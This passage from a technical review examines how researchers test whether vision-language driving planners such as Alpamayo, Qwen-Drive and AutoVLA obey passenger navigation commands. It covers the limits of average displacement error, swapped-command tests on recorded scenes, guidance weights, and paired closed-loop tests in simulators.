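The command reduced the error by at most 5 centimeters, and it slightly increased the error for two models tested before fine-tuning. One of these, Impromptu VLA, had never been trained to take instructions, and the researchers included it as a negative control. Its error still changed slightly but measurably, so adding words to a prompt can alter ADE even when a model has not learned to follow them.

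Fine-tuning had a much larger effect, reducing ADE by 23 to 59 percent. Most of this improvement remained without the passenger's commands. For Alpamayo 1.5, the error fell from 1.887 to 0.775 meters with the commands and from 1.863 to 0.772 meters without them, a reduction of 59 percent in both cases. The reductions with and without commands were 50 and 51 percent for Alpamayo 2 Super, and 23 and 21 percent for Qwen-Drive.

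The models may have improved because they had adapted to the camera and the local roads. All four received images from a single front camera, and Alpamayo 2 Super received black images in place of six missing views. The models may also have learned to recognize turns from the scene and the car's motion. Before fine-tuning, Alpamayo 1.5 predicted 30 percent of left turns and 6 percent of right turns. Afterward, it predicted 83 percent of each. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer caution that this doesn't show that the navigation text caused the gain.

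A small average effect can also hide a larger effect near the turn. The researchers sampled the drives every half second, so 5,012 moments spread over 135 directions is about 19 seconds per direction. The models predicted only three seconds ahead, so for much of that time the turn may have been too far ahead for the command to improve the score. If a command reduced the error by half a meter in one moment out of ten and had no effect in the others, the average improvement would be 5 centimeters.

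The same averaging hides failures to turn. Before fine-tuning, Impromptu VLA had a relatively low ADE but predicted none of the left turns and only 1 percent of the right turns. It could score well on the long straight stretches while failing at the maneuvers the passenger had asked for.

The ADE comparison can therefore miss a planner's ability to respond to commands. The passenger's directions did not measurably lower ADE for fine-tuned Alpamayo 2 Super, but when given swapped commands 15 meters before the stop line, the model made the requested maneuver 31 percentage points more often than without a command. Giving the commands in advance does not fix this problem, because they still match the recorded path.

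### How much the car's own motion predicts

On the same passenger drives, Martinez-Sanchez and Greer used a formula that simply extends the car's current motion. Its ADE was 1.331 meters, lower than that of either Alpamayo model before fine-tuning.

This is possible because speed has a large influence on ADE. Suppose a car changes lanes over three seconds. One planner predicts the speed correctly but misses the lane change, so its path is off by 0, 1 and 3 meters at one-second intervals, an ADE of 1.33 meters. Another predicts the lane change but overestimates the speed by 1 meter per second, so its path is too long by 1, 2 and 3 meters, an ADE of 2 meters. The first planner gets the better score, even though it would have failed to comply if the passenger had asked for the lane change.

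Zhai and colleagues raised this weakness for nuScenes in 2023, in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, and Li and colleagues returned to it in 2024, in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* "Ego status" means the car's own motion. According to *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), both papers found effects indicating that this motion influences short-range errors more than scene understanding does.

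*The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* finds a similar pattern in KITScenes, a newer dataset. Continuing at the current velocity gave a lower ADE over three seconds than several of the tested models did. Epona, a model that predicts future video along with the car's path, did better than this method at intersections but worse in ordinary driving and at night. A benchmark made up mostly of ordinary driving could therefore rank Epona below this method, even though Epona predicts better at intersections, where commands usually matter most.

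*Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (Yang et al., 2026) compiles nuScenes results that show how well a simple planner can score. Ego-MLP, a small network that plans from the car's motion, has an average error of 0.35 meters over predictions of one to three seconds. The error is 0.37 meters for VAD, which processes camera images, and 2.81 meters for OpenEMMA. The figures come from different papers, so small differences may not mean much, but OpenEMMA's error is about eight times Ego-MLP's.

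OpenEMMA is thus a weak planner by this measure, and its results in the doScenes study don't show what a stronger planner would gain from the same text. A planner that already predicts speed and direction accurately leaves less error for a matched command to remove. MIC Lab's validation error of 0.358 meters is close to Ego-MLP's, although the two results may use different scenes or averaging. At these short ranges, even the challenge winner's score is little evidence that a planner needs language.

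Some newer tests reduce the advantage of predicting routine motion. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) introduces AD-MCQ, a multiple-choice test in which a model selects a five-second path. The paper starts with 514,781 pairs of scenes and paths from WOD-E2E and a private collection. A harder set of questions excludes slow and routine straight driving and keeps stops, hard braking and turns of more than 25 degrees. Each of these questions includes the constant-velocity path as a wrong answer.

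The Waymo challenge based on WOD-E2E reports a score from expert ratings alongside ADE. The two can improve by different amounts. *NTR* (2026) describes a training method that reduced ADE over five seconds by 10.30 percent compared with an otherwise identical planner, but raised the rating score by only 3.68 percent.

Neither approach tests whether a planner would respond to a different command. The models tested on AD-MCQ receive a navigation instruction along with the images and past motion, and the correct answer is still the recorded path. In WOD-E2E, the label comes from the route driven, so a sharp left turn is labeled "left". That label could help a model reject the constant-velocity path, but the question doesn't test what the model would choose if the label were "right".

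## Changing the command on a recorded scene

A researcher can rerun a planner on the same recorded frames with a different command, but she cannot send the driver back to the intersection with that command. She can learn different things from the second run, depending on what she compares it with.

Suppose the planner plans a left turn when told "turn left here" and something else when told "go straight on". Comparing the two plans, without using the recorded path, is enough to show that the planner is sensitive to the command. Showing that it complies requires a rule for deciding which plans count as going straight on. Testing whether the car could carry out the new plan safely requires road users who react to the car and camera views from wherever the plan leads, and recorded frames provide neither.

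### Rules for what counts as obeying

Researchers use different rules to decide whether a plan follows a command. doPlan, by Roy, Tandon and colleagues, counts a plan as going left if its last point, five seconds ahead, is at least 1 meter to the left. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer use the car's predicted heading over the last half-second of the plan, counting a change of more than 30 degrees as a turn and anything less as "straight". A plan that bends 20 degrees to the left and ends 5 meters to the side would count as obeying "turn left" under the first rule and "go straight" under the second. A gentle curve in the road could produce such a plan even if the command had no effect on the planner.

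Other rules use the map. *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds alternative commands to nearly 15,000 intersection scenarios and scores whether each plan follows the requested route. In *PlanContext*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) compare the end of each plan with both the original and requested routes. A plan counts as obedient only if it ends at least half a meter closer to the requested route than to the original, so following a bend that both routes share isn't enough.

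Li and colleagues also check safety. The car's whole outline must stay on the permitted road at all eight points of a four-second plan, and the plan must pass NAVSIM's tests for collisions, traffic lights and other hazards. These checks catch a plan that cuts across a sidewalk. But the other vehicles still move as they did in the recording, so a van that braked to let the recorded car turn left will still brake when the new plan goes straight.

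In closed loop, a researcher can also distinguish a car that never attempts a turn from one that attempts it and fails. On the AlpaSim turns that Gao and colleagues tested, the planner WA-JEPA did not take the turn in 42 percent of cases. UniAD left the road in 50 percent, though its plan might have looked like a good left turn on a frozen frame.

### Why the error against the log should rise

In the example from the first section, a slightly wide left turn had an ADE of 1 meter against the recorded left turn, and a straight path had an ADE of 5 meters. If the researcher changes the command to "go straight on" but still scores against the recording, a planner that obeys gets a worse score than one that ignores the command and turns left.

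| Planner | ADE with "turn left here" | ADE with "go straight on" |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the command | 1 m | 5 m |
| Ignores it and predicts the driver | 1 m | 1 m |

An obedient planner's ADE should rise after a swap, but a rise doesn't prove obedience. A planner that responded to "go straight on" by stopping at the first predicted point, 6 meters ahead, would have an error of about 4.6 meters, almost as high as the obedient planner's.

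The rise should also be small when the requested maneuver is still far off. If only one command in ten asks for a maneuver within the planner's horizon, and obeying a swapped command adds 4 meters in each of those cases, the average over all commands rises by 0.4 meters.

### Four conditions in doPlan

Roy, Tandon and colleagues tested four planners on doPlan without training them on it. Each planner received its usual camera views at one moment near the start of an annotated window and predicted the next five seconds under four conditions:

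- no command;
- the matched command, which an annotator had written for that window;
- an unrelated command, written for a different recording;
- a swapped command, produced by a rule that turns, for example, "change to the right lane" into "change to the left lane".

Computing limits restricted the test to 4,334 commands, and AutoVLA gave unusable output for 19 of them. The table shows the ADE for the remaining 4,315.

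| Planner | No command | Matched | Unrelated | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEMMA | 3.342 m | 3.307 m | 3.359 m | 3.340 m |
| AutoVLA | 2.663 m | 2.784 m | 2.846 m | 2.872 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.979 m | 2.100 m | 2.106 m | 2.081 m |
| Alpamayo 2.0 | 1.451 m | 1.834 m | 1.816 m | 1.858 m |

Switching from matched to swapped commands raised AutoVLA's error by 9 centimeters, the largest increase of any model. Alpamayo 1.5's plans were slightly closer to the recording with swapped commands than with matched ones. Alpamayo 2.0 responded mainly to the presence of a command. Adding any text raised its error by 37 to 41 centimeters, while the choice of text changed it by at most 4 centimeters.

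Roy, Tandon and colleagues conclude that the planners do not reliably distinguish the intended command from the wrong ones. The table alone only weakly supports this. The researchers could match 2,161 commands to a maneuver in the log, and only 9.8 percent of those maneuvers began within the five seconds that the planners predicted. For most of the others, a planner that understood the command might have had little reason to change its plan yet.

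ADE can also stay the same when a new command changes the plan. If one command moves the plan a meter to the left of the recorded path and another moves it a meter to the right, both plans have the same ADE.

### Trajectory separation and guidance

To measure the response directly, Roy, Tandon and colleagues compare the two plans with each other. They call the average distance between them trajectory separation:

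$$S = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\lVert \hat{p}^{\text{matched}}(t_k) - \hat{p}^{\text{swapped}}(t_k)\rVert_2$$

The *p̂* terms are the car's predicted positions under the matched and swapped commands, at ten times *t*ₖ spaced half a second apart. The formula does not use the recorded path. In the intersection example, a planner that made the wide left turn on one command and went straight on the other would have a separation of about 4.5 meters over the example's three points.

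The researchers measured separation in Alpamayo 2.0, which has an adjustable setting for how strongly navigation commands guide its plan. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Centroid Steering*, describe the standard form of such guidance. The planner makes one prediction with the command and one without, then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat{Y} = F(I, \varnothing) + w\,\bigl(F(I, c) - F(I, \varnothing)\bigr)$$

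*F* is the planner, *I* the camera images, *c* the command, ∅ an empty command and *w* the guidance weight. A weight of 1 gives the planner's ordinary prediction with the command. If the command moves the end of the path 20 centimeters to the left at that weight, a weight of 3 moves it 60 centimeters.

This method can help when the planner already responds in the right direction. Hu and colleagues report that it raised success on a closed-loop benchmark from 65.8 to 70.9 percent compared with SimLingo, although the commands there match the route that the car is supposed to drive. It can't correct a wrong response. When a researcher swaps *c* for another command *c′* in the formula, the terms without a command cancel, and the difference between the two guided plans is

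$$w\,\bigl(F(I, c) - F(I, c')\bigr)$$

Separation under this formula grows in proportion to *w*, whether the original difference was a correct response, a wrong one or an irrelevant wobble.

Alpamayo 2.0 came fairly close to this pattern. The last column multiplies its separation at a weight of 1 by each weight.

| Guidance weight | Measured separation | Separation if exactly proportional |
|---|---|---|
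| 1.0 | 0.219 m | 0.219 m |
| 2.0 | 0.375 m | 0.438 m |
| 3.0 (default) | 0.533 m | 0.657 m |
| 4.0 | 0.679 m | 0.876 m |

Separation rose with each increase in guidance weight. Roy, Tandon and colleagues held the model's written reasoning and random noise fixed across weights, so the increase comes from the guidance. In one scene, swapping "right lane" for "left lane" moved the plan by an average of 0.95 meters at a weight of 1 and by 3.84 meters under stronger guidance. Alpamayo 2.0 is therefore sensitive to its commands, but the rise in separation from 0.219 to 0.679 meters does not alone show whether it carries them out.

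### Movement toward the requested side

To test compliance, Roy, Tandon and colleagues used the 612 requests for a single left or right turn that had a matching turn in the log. Only about 27 of those turns (4.4 percent) began within five seconds.

On these turns, Alpamayo 2.0's plan ended at least 1 meter toward the requested side 49.3 percent of the time with the matched command and 48.0 percent without any command. With so few turns, the difference is about one prediction, even if the planner made three predictions for each turn. At a guidance weight of 1, there was no increase. The baseline without a command matters because the scene and the car's motion were enough to produce nearly half of the requested movements.

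The researchers ran a second check that did not depend on detecting when a turn began. They took 129 commands for which the human driver had moved at least 1 meter toward the requested side within five seconds. They ran Alpamayo 2.0 three times on each command and three times on its reversal, pairing runs that used the same random seed. They counted a pair as consistent if the plan moved left for the left command and right for the right command. None of the 387 pairs was consistent at any guidance weight.

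A consistent pair requires endpoints at least 2 meters apart, 1 meter to each side. If two plans separate at a steady rate over five seconds, an average separation of 0.533 meters puts their endpoints only about 1 meter apart. That average covers all 4,315 commands, most of which concerned later maneuvers, so it may understate the response in these 129 scenes. Still, a planner can respond measurably to a change of command and never satisfy both commands.

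The zero result has two weaknesses. The 387 predictions are not independent trials, because the three for each command share a scene. The researchers also reversed the directions mechanically, so some commands may have asked for a street or lane that did not exist. Roy, Tandon and colleagues therefore call the result a diagnostic rather than a complete measure of compliance. A study by You and colleagues also used paired tests on recorded scenes, but with feasible alternative commands. It likewise found that planners succeeded on both commands less often than their success on single commands would suggest.

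### AutoVLA's response as the turn approaches

The same dataset gives a more favorable result for AutoVLA. For 1,483 commands matched to a left or right turn, Roy, Tandon and colleagues compared the planned heading under the original command with the heading under its reversal:

$$R_i = d_i\,(\theta_i^{\text{original}} - \theta_i^{\text{reversed}})$$

Here *θ* is the predicted heading, and *d* is +1 if the original command is to turn left and −1 if it is to turn right. A positive *R* means the original command turned the plan further toward the commanded side than the reversed command did.

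The table gives the average *R* for each planner, grouped by the time left until the recorded turn.

| Planner | Up to 5 s | 5–10 s | 10–30 s | 30–60 s | More than 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | +0.818 | +0.546 | +0.282 | +0.267 | +0.199 |
| Alpamayo 2.0 | +0.006 | −0.080 | +0.051 | +0.025 | +0.057 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | −0.022 | +0.037 | −0.001 | +0.045 | −0.008 |
| OpenEMMA | −0.001 | +0.003 | −0.004 | 0.000 | +0.003 |

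AutoVLA responds in the right direction, and most strongly when the turn is near. The other three show little consistent response. The paper does not give a unit for *R*, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. In radians, 0.818 would be a difference of about 47 degrees between the two plans, but in degrees it would be barely noticeable.

A positive *R* is stronger evidence than separation because it depends on the direction of the change, but it does not prove compliance. If a planner turns 40 degrees left when told to go left and 10 degrees left when told to go right, *R* is positive even though the planner disobeys the second command.

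AutoVLA's response more than a minute before the turn is harder to interpret. It may be moving into the correct lane early, as a driver reasonably might, or starting to turn as soon as it reads the word "left". Roy, Tandon and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The times in the table are measured from the moment of the test because doPlan has no speaking times.

### Frozen at 15, 5 and 0 meters from the stop line

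Martinez-Sanchez and Greer avoided the long wait for a maneuver by testing planners right before intersections. They used 321 recorded encounters in which the driver had made a randomly assigned legal maneuver, and froze each recording 15, 5 and 0 meters from a hand-marked stop line. At each distance, they gave each planner a command for every legal maneuver and also ran it without a command. The camera frames and the car's recent motion stayed the same.

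Counterfactual accuracy is the share of swapped commands for which the planner predicts the requested maneuver:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{cf}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[M(S_i, \ell_i; \epsilon_i) = m(\ell_i)\bigr]$$

*N* is the number of swapped commands, *S* the frozen scene, ℓ the command and *ε* the planner's random noise. *M* is the planned maneuver and *m*(ℓ) is the commanded one. The bracketed term is 1 when the two maneuvers match and 0 otherwise.

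Some plans match a swapped command by luck, so the researchers also score the plan made without a command against the same requests. Counterfactual gain is the difference in percentage points:

$$\mathrm{Gain}_{\text{cf}} = 100\,(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{cf}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\varnothing})$$

For instance, if the driver turned left in 100 encounters and the researcher tells the planner to go straight in each, it may do so 40 times. If it would have gone straight 25 times without any command, its accuracy is 40 percent, but its gain from the command is only 15 percentage points.

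The table gives accuracy in percent, with the gain in brackets.

| Planner | 15 m | 5 m | Stop line, as driven | Stop line, shown as parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 31 (+2) | 27 (+2) | 23 (+1) | 27 (0) |
| Alpamayo 1.5, fine-tuned | 24 (+4) | 13 (+3) | 1 (0) | 19 (0) |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 32 (+8) | 10 (+2) | 2 (0) | 15 (−1) |
| Alpamayo 2 Super, fine-tuned | 55 (+31) | 25 (+18) | 4 (+3) | 34 (+15) |
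| Qwen-Drive, sentence | 43 (+19) | 34 (+21) | – | – |
| Qwen-Drive, discrete command | 78 (+54) | 89 (+77) | 93 (+86) | 21 (+15) |
| Qwen-Drive, fine-tuned | 42 (+17) | 35 (+22) | 45 (+42) | 59 (+33) |
| Impromptu VLA | 29 (0) | 27 (0) | 29 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Impromptu VLA, fine-tuned | 29 (0) | 14 (−1) | 7 (+4) | 0 (0) |

The two dashes are there because the paper prints the same stop-line figures for both versions of Qwen-Drive and describes them as results with the discrete command.

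Impromptu VLA shows why accuracy needs a baseline. It was never trained to take instructions and its gain is zero, yet it matched 29 percent of the swapped commands at 15 meters. It almost never predicts turns, and a planner that always goes straight is scored as correct whenever the swapped command is "go straight". Given the mix of intersections in the test, such a planner would score about 32 percent if the drivers had made each legal maneuver equally often.

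Qwen-Drive has the clearest success. It accepts a discrete command, a label for the maneuver, as well as free text. With the label, it made the requested maneuver 78 percent of the time at 15 meters and 89 percent at 5 meters, compared with 43 and 34 percent when given the sentence alone. The frames were the same, so neither the scene nor the approach can explain the difference. The planner could plan the alternative maneuvers but often failed to work out the request from the sentence. A test that supplied both inputs would overstate how well it understands a passenger.

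These results also make it harder to attribute the other planners' failures to the recorded approach. If that approach had made the alternatives impossible to plan, no planner should have scored 89 percent at 5 meters. But the rule checks only the final heading, so some of Qwen-Drive's plans may have crossed a curb or another car's path.

Fine-tuned Alpamayo 2 Super gained 31 points at 15 meters, even though passenger directions had almost no effect on its ADE. Its accuracy fell closer to the intersection, to 25 percent at 5 meters and 4 percent at the stop line.

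Fine-tuning had a different effect on Alpamayo 1.5. The model became much better at predicting recorded turns, but its accuracy on swapped commands at the stop line fell from 23 to 1 percent. Its gain was close to zero both before and after, so it had ignored the commands all along and did not become less obedient. Its accuracy fell because, as it got better at predicting what the driver did, fewer of its mistakes happened to match a swapped command. This is the pattern expected of a planner that ignores commands, as in the example of 100 approaches.

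### When the approach has already decided

Martinez-Sanchez and Greer also tested the stop line using the version described earlier, in which the car appeared to be parked. In that version, fine-tuned Alpamayo 2 Super's accuracy rose from 4 to 34 percent.

The planner's use of the command accounts for less than half of this rise. Without a command, the share of swapped requests that its plans matched rose 18 points, from 1 percent as driven to 19 percent when parked. With the approach hidden, the planner repeated the driver's maneuver less closely, so more of its default plans matched the request by chance. The remaining 12 points are the increase in gain, from 3 to 15.

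Qwen-Drive with its discrete command fell instead, from 93 to 21 percent. Perhaps it continued to plan for a parked car. Impromptu VLA's accuracy fell to zero in the same condition, which suggests that a plan to stay put does not count as going straight. Because the parked version changes both the image and motion histories, Martinez-Sanchez and Greer propose changing them separately to find out how much each contributes.

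A planner that keeps to the driver's maneuver at the stop line may also be right to do so, because a maneuver that is legal at the intersection can still be illegal from the car's lane or unsafe at its current speed. The later the researcher swaps the command, the harder it is to tell a planner that ignores the passenger's command from one that rightly keeps to the driver's maneuver because it is too late to change.

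### Swaps that a planner should not carry out

Li and colleagues changed the navigation command between left, straight and right in 5,911 NAVSIM scenes and tested 23 planners on the resulting 9,561 cases. For each swap, they decided whether a good planner should follow the new command, reject it, wait, or finish its current maneuver, depending on the road and the car's motion.

| Situation after the swap | Right response | Cases | Mean success |
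|---|---|---|---|
| The requested route branches off within 2 seconds | Follow it | 334 | 10.0% |
| It branches off in 4.5 to 8 seconds | Wait | 251 | 62.9% |
| There is no such route or lane nearby | Reject the command | 5,285 | 73.3% |
| The car is at least 5 meters into another branch | Reject the command | 580 | 35.0% |
| There is a suitable lane on the requested side | Change lanes | 2,716 | 0.5% |
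| The car is already moving sideways | Finish the maneuver | 395 | 85.5% |

The best planner, OneVL, succeeded on 22.5 percent of the route changes that the car could make at once. To succeed, a planner has to take the original route under the original command and the new route under the new one, and the second plan must also stay on the road and pass the safety checks. Some failures may therefore be plans that followed the new command but left the road or failed a safety check. Three reviewers checked 11,500 of the automatic verdicts and disagreed with about 0.7 percent, so simple scoring errors are unlikely to explain the low scores.

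The table also shows why a single average would mislead. In more than half of the cases, the commanded route does not exist, and a planner that ignores its commands has a good chance of passing them. DynVLA never succeeded when it should have followed the new route, but averaged 64.5 percent across the three situations in which it should wait or reject the command. StateMLP, which responds to commands with little regard for whether the road allows them, followed 15.6 percent of the feasible route changes but averaged only 8.7 percent in those three situations.

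The lane-change result is less convincing. "Left" in these tests is a navigation label, and a planner that learned it as an instruction for the next junction may not change lanes immediately. A small movement within the lane gets no credit, and the map does not always show whether crossing the lane marking is legal. The 0.5 percent success rate may reflect the meaning of the label as much as the planner's obedience.

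Obeying an impossible command can make driving worse. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) tested planners with commands that conflict with the scene. AutoVLA, the planner with the clearest directional response in doPlan, had the largest drop in NAVSIM driving score, from 88.2 to 70.7, and often left the drivable area. A test that counted every change toward the requested side as a success would have passed some of these plans.

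Even among route changes that Li and colleagues consider feasible, planners succeeded less often when the change was more urgent, falling from 15.6 percent of the least urgent cases to 3.2 percent of the most urgent. This resembles Alpamayo 2 Super's decline toward the stop line, although the cases differ in more than urgency.

### Horizons, random noise and missing cameras

A planner's horizon may be too short to show whether it obeys. Impromptu VLA predicts only three seconds ahead. If a car 15 meters from the stop line is braking for a corner, its plan may end before the heading has changed by 30 degrees. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer's rule would then classify the start of a correct turn as "straight". The planner would fail every command to turn and pass every command to go straight, whether or not it was obeying. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer used each planner's full horizon, from 3 to 6.4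 seconds, which makes more turns visible but tests some planners for longer than others. Li and colleagues reduce the problem by requiring a response only when the routes divide within the first two seconds of a four-second plan.

A planner that ignores its command can appear to obey by chance. Suppose it picks left or straight with equal probability. If the two runs use independent random numbers, it will go left on "turn left" and straight on "go straight on" in a quarter of all pairs. If both runs use the same seed, it will produce the same plan twice and can never satisfy both commands. Fixing the seed removes this source of false success, but one seed may still be unusual. Repeating the same command with several seeds shows how much the plan varies by chance, and Martinez-Sanchez and Greer list such runs among their next steps. Their encounters come from only 117 distinct intersections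 in one city, so results from the same intersection are not independent.

As in the ADE comparison, the planners in the frozen-intersection test were given only the front camera view, and a planner that cannot see the side street may have good reason not to turn into it. Roy, Tandon and colleagues avoided this problem in doPlan by giving each planner its usual cameras, but few of their commands called for any action within the next five seconds. Fine-tuning also switched Qwen-Drive from reasoning in text before it plans to planning directly, so comparing its scores before and after does not isolate the effect of the new training data.

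## Tests and data that contain both alternatives

A planner tested on a recorded frame can only propose a different maneuver. Testing whether it can carry one out requires a second drive from the same starting point. Simulators, path generators and randomized road tests each approximate that second drive, but each relies on an assumption to replace the observation missing from the log.

### Two commands from one starting state

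Language2Drive runs a planner twice from the same simulated moment. The map, the car's recent motion, the other road users and the random seed are the same in both runs, and only the command differs. The command might be to turn left in one run and to drive straight on in the other. Both commands are feasible, but no single drive can satisfy both. Both runs are closed-loop, so they can diverge after the start.

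The second drive therefore takes place, but in a simulator. Testing this way assumes that the simulated streets, traffic and images are realistic enough for a failure in the simulator to predict a failure on the road.

A program checks each completed drive against a criterion specific to its command. For "turn left", the car must leave the junction by the left exit. For "Park in space B204", the default rule requires the car to fit the space to within 0.2 meters, point within 15 degrees of the right heading and stand still for three seconds. A command to hold a set speed applies to a marked stretch of road, and a car that stops before reaching it fails. A successful run must also fail the opposite command's criterion and meet the deadline without colliding, running a red light or leaving the road. The planner never receives the target positions or reference paths that the checker uses.

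Individual success is the percentage of runs that carry out their own command. Paired success is the percentage of pairs in which both runs do. If *s*₀ and *s*₁ are 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all pairs, then

$$\text{individual} = 100\left\langle \frac{s_0+s_1}{2}\right\rangle, \qquad \text{paired} = 100\,\langle s_0 s_1\rangle$$

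Suppose a planner turns left whatever the command. In every left-or-straight pair it succeeds once and fails once, so its individual success is 100 × (1 + 0)/2 = 50 and its paired success is 100 × (1 × 0) = 0. For any planner, the gap between the two scores is half the percentage of pairs with exactly one success.

### What a paired test rules out

You and colleagues prove that a planner whose driving does not depend on the command has a paired success of zero, provided that both runs use identical random numbers. The two runs start with the same images and motion, so the planner takes the same first action in both. The simulator then produces the same next image, which leads to the same next action, and so on, so both runs follow the same path. That path cannot meet both criteria, because meeting one means failing the other. At most one run in each pair succeeds, which also limits individual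 success to 50%.

The proof fails if the random numbers differ. A planner that ignores the commands and picks a maneuver at random can then complete up to a quarter of its pairs, as it can on frozen frames. Setting the same seed is meant to prevent this, but You and colleagues warn that software running in parallel may still draw different numbers.

A single completed pair therefore doesn't prove that the command made the difference. You et al. checked how much the driving varies anyway by repeating commands and removing them, but only for two versions of SimLingo on three pairs.

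A planner can follow commands and still fail a pair. It may start the correct turn both times but hit a curb during one of them. Passing a pair requires driving skill as well as obedience, so a low score can come from a lack of either.

### Six planners in CARLA

The main test runs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and has 64 pairs of commands, divided equally among single maneuvers, behavior to maintain over a stretch of road, named destinations, and instructions with several steps. Each command comes in three wordings, so every planner completes 384 runs, which form 192 pairs. The table converts the published percentages into counts.

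| Planner | Successful runs (of 384) | Completed pairs (of 192) | Successes without a counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 47 | 0 | 47 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 31 | 2 | 27 |
| SimLingo | 30 | 2 | 26 |
| Qwen-Drive | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| OneVL | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Impromptu VLA | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All six | 118 (of 2,304) | 4 (of 1,152) | 110 |

Of the 118 successes, 110 (93.2 percent) have no successful counterpart. This is the central finding of You and colleagues, who attribute it to planners that keep executing one preferred behavior.

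The figure is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because it depends heavily on the planners' low success rate. If each planner's successes fell at random among its runs, at the rates in the table, the six planners would together complete about five pairs, and about 91 percent of their successes would lack a counterpart. The observed results are close to that. LMDrive's successes are not random from run to run, since it carried out 14 of its 128 commands in all three wordings, but they are too few for the absence of pairs to mean much. The finding that only 5 percent of the runs succeeded is firmer.

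The planners completed four pairs, but none in all three wordings. SimLingo completed two, both at junctions and each in only one wording. At one of these junctions, it went straight on with all three wordings of the command to do so, but turned left with only one wording of the command to turn left. One of Alpamayo 1.5's pairs consisted of commands to pass a vehicle and to stay behind it. The researchers used a single seed, so the wording may not explain these differences.

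The planners could follow almost no instructions with several steps. They failed all 504 runs that required them to visit places in order, choose according to a condition or return to a remembered place.

You et al. also report much higher scores under looser criteria. SimLingo's paired success rises from 1.04 to 35.94 percent, and Alpamayo 1.5's from 1.04 to 30.73 percent. But the looser rules don't always require a run to fail the opposite criterion, so the same drive may pass both. For example, a parking command can count as fulfilled when the car passes through an enlarged area around the space without stopping, so a car that drives past two neighboring spaces could be counted as reaching both.

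### Unfamiliar simulators and adapters

The low scores could reflect the test setup more than the planners' use of language. Of the 64 pairs, 45 take place on maps built for the benchmark, including 24 in an underground parking garage. OneVL learned from real recordings in NAVSIM and Qwen-Drive from real recordings in Waymo's data, but both had to drive from simulated images. Each planner also needs an adapter, software that converts the simulator's images and text into the planner's usual format and turns the planner's output into steering and braking. For Qwen-Drive, OneVL and Impromptu VLA, the adapter requested a new plan only once per simulated second.

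In a separate test of ordinary driving, the planners drove 24 routes without passenger commands. One of the scores multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for slowness. On a scale from 0 to 1, SimLingo scored 0.77, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 0.30, LMDrive 0.27, OneVL 0.05, Impromptu VLA 0.02 and Qwen-Drive less than 0.01. A planner that makes as little progress as the last three cannot complete a turn on request, however it interprets the command. Those three account for only 10 of the 118 successes, and their failures are poor evidence about how they respond to language.

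Qwen-Drive's results call for particular caution. On real frames five meters from the stop line, it planned 89 percent of the swapped maneuvers when it received them as labels, but in CARLA it succeeded in 7 of 384 runs. The two tests differed in task, form of command, and nearly everything else about the setup.

SimLingo drove the ordinary CARLA routes far better than the others, yet it carried out only 13 of 96 commands for single maneuvers. Its failures are therefore harder to attribute to poor driving.

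You and colleagues answer the objection that the tasks were too hard by reporting that privileged runs, which use information withheld from the planners, completed both commands of every pair under three seeds. This is good evidence that the tasks are physically possible and that the two criteria work as intended. It doesn't show that a planner could have succeeded from its camera images through its adapter. Human reviewers partly addressed this by checking that the targets could be identified from the images and other information available to the planner.

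The privileged runs are also better documented for the reconstructed streets than for CARLA. For the 30 pairs in reconstructed streets, the paper reports 180 successful runs, which matches three seeds for each of the two commands in a pair. For CARLA, it reports 47 targeted live checks and states that these do not cover the full pool from which the tasks came.

### Reconstructed streets

The reconstructed scenes partly address the objection about unfamiliar surroundings. You and colleagues selected 23 scenes that software had rebuilt from real recordings, and ran eight planners on 30 pairs in the AlpaSim simulator. In its 60 runs, Alpamayo 1.5 had no collisions, never left the road, and had a driving score of 97.17 out of 100, but it carried out only 7 of the 60 commands and completed no pair. Alpamayo 2 Super carried out 8 and also completed no pair, and poor driving doesn't explain either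 result.

The driving score hardly reflects whether the planner obeys the command. It measures progress along a reference path and counts any position within five meters of that path, which can include the next lane. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 100 both when told to keep its lane and when told to change lanes, even though it failed to change lanes.

Some of the commands require more precision than a passenger would. Of the 30 pairs, 21 concern speed, and one of these contrasts 19.25–20.75 km/h with 21.25–22.75 km/h. Another applies to a stretch of road only 1.5 meters long. A planner could interpret such a command correctly and still miss the speed range.

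Alpamayo 1.5's speeds under the two commands, however, differed by a median of only 0.21 km/h, and its positions by 0.15 meters. SimLingo responded much more, with median differences of 3.51 km/h and 2.61 meters. It completed the only successful pair among the 240 that the eight planners attempted, by driving at 3–7 km/h under one command and 8–12 km/h under the other. Impromptu VLA's runs differed even more, by 4.36 km/h and 3.07 meters, but it carried out none of its 60 commands.

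### Paired predictions on recorded scenes

You et al. also wrote pairs of commands for recorded scenes and scored the predicted paths without driving them. Each recording shows only one drive, so these tests rely on a rule that defines acceptable paths and a judgment that both commands were feasible. They avoid unfamiliar simulated images, and some give clearer evidence of one-sided behavior than the CARLA tests do.

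On 241 pairs from WOD-E2E, the planner DriveMA-2B carried out 38.38 percent of the commands, but it carried out both commands in only three pairs (1.24 percent). If its successes had been spread at random, it would have completed about 35 pairs. The other three planners carried out 34 to 35 percent of the commands and completed no pairs. Planners that make nearly the same plan whatever the command would be expected to show such a large gap. No turns remained in the final set, so the result covers only choices of speed and choices between stopping and continuing.

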